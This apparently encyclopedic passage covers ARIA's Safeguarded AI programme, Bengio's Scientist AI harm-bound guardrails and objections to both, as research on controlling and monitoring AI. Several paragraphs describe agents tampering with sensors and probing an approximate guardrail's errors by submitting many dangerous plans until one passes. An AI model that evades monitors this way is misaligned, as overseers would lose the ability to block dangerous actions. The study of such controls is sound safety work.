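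Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan was to contain a frontier AI system in a secure facility and use it to produce narrower systems with mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA planned to award £18 million to a single organisation for the machine-learning work.

ARIA cancelled that award in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. He therefore considered a dedicated machine-learning team much less valuable than when the programme began, and thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no team. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page reports that the programme then dropped a planned second round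 of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity.

Dalrymple became technical adviser and Nora Ammann took over as director. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 thesis for the programme, moves the £18 million to an open-source toolkit for building models and checking proofs. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement to release powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. By late 2026, ARIA was inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team would then attack the software. In one earlier project, researchers interviewed more than 80 people who work in medicine supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

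The new focus makes the world model easier to write, because a program's code determines most of what the program does. The toolkit is still meant to handle uncertain physical systems, with specifications such as a limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

| | Proved | Demonstrated | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian harm bound | Upper bounds on harm, given the true theory and exact inference | A trade-off between safety and reward in a small game | A guardrail for advanced agents |
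| Scientist AI | The inequality with C and R | No working system in the published papers | Honest forecasts and vetoes from a highly capable system |
| Safeguarded AI | Nothing general, as each proof covers one system and its assumptions | Models of medicine supply chains | Verified software and infrastructure, built largely by AI agents |

### Objections and the proponents' replies

Engineers can measure how often a power line fails, but nobody has a comparable model of how millions of people will react to a rumour or how a new molecule will affect every patient. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can be deliberately pessimistic, or can be a distribution over models. This works for a power grid, because some plans remain acceptable even with a pessimistic failure rate. But a model broad enough to include everything people might do after reading an AI's answer could make almost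 every answer look dangerous. Bengio and colleagues reply that a prior over all programs includes any theory someone could write down. They also hope to derive bounds from partial theories, much as people imagine a few ways a plan could go wrong, but have not yet done so.

Ammann proposes continually checking whether new observations fit the model. This would catch some errors, but not misspecifications like those in the lockdown study, where models that assumed different causes could fit the same data on deaths. AI systems can help write the models, but the tug-of-war and canoe programs show that machine-written code can run without errors and still contain a wrong assumption.

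A specification can also leave out something important. The limit on hospital blackouts, for example, does not protect people who use breathing machines at home. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications, or a distribution over them, and having the public deliberate about acceptable risks. Ammann's programme includes work on helping people state their requirements and find missing cases. Bengio and colleagues would treat different readings of a rule as competing theories and apply the cautious bound to them. This helps more with ambiguity than with omissions, because the bound cannot account for a reading that is missing from all the theories.

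The guardrail does help with one important ambiguity. The theories "harm occurred" and "a sensor recorded harm" predict the same data while the sensor works, so such data cannot distinguish them. With a small enough α, both theories remain under consideration. If tampering with the sensor is harmful under the first theory, the guardrail can block an agent's first attempt to tamper.

Exact inference over all possible world models is intractable. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to approximate the posterior in advance, as causal foundation models do, and having it abstain when it is too uncertain. For formal proofs, Ammann proposes having AI search for a proof and a small, trusted program check it, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one.

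An approximate guardrail has no such checker, and an agent may find its errors, which Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem. If the guardrail wrongly passes one dangerous plan in 10,000, and its errors are independent, an agent that submits 10,000 dangerous plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. According to TRT World, Bengio says a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so LawZero hopes to demonstrate the method and then persuade governments, donors or AI companies to fund training at the scale of frontier systems.

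Companies may not want to wait for AI built on explicit world models. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports Bengio's view that most leading laboratories still favour autonomous agents because they are under pressure to make quick profits and cut costs. He says Scientist AI could supervise those agents without replacing them, but that any technical solution also needs strong governance. Dalrymple and colleagues think systems with safety guarantees could remain competitive. They also think that above some level of risk, developers should have to prove their systems are safe.

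ARIA's change of plan is evidence that competition is a serious problem. The agency had hypothesized that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but says fast progress disproved this. Its new strategy depends less on every developer accepting a gatekeeper, because a verified firewall could help protect a water system from an attacker whose AI has no safeguards.
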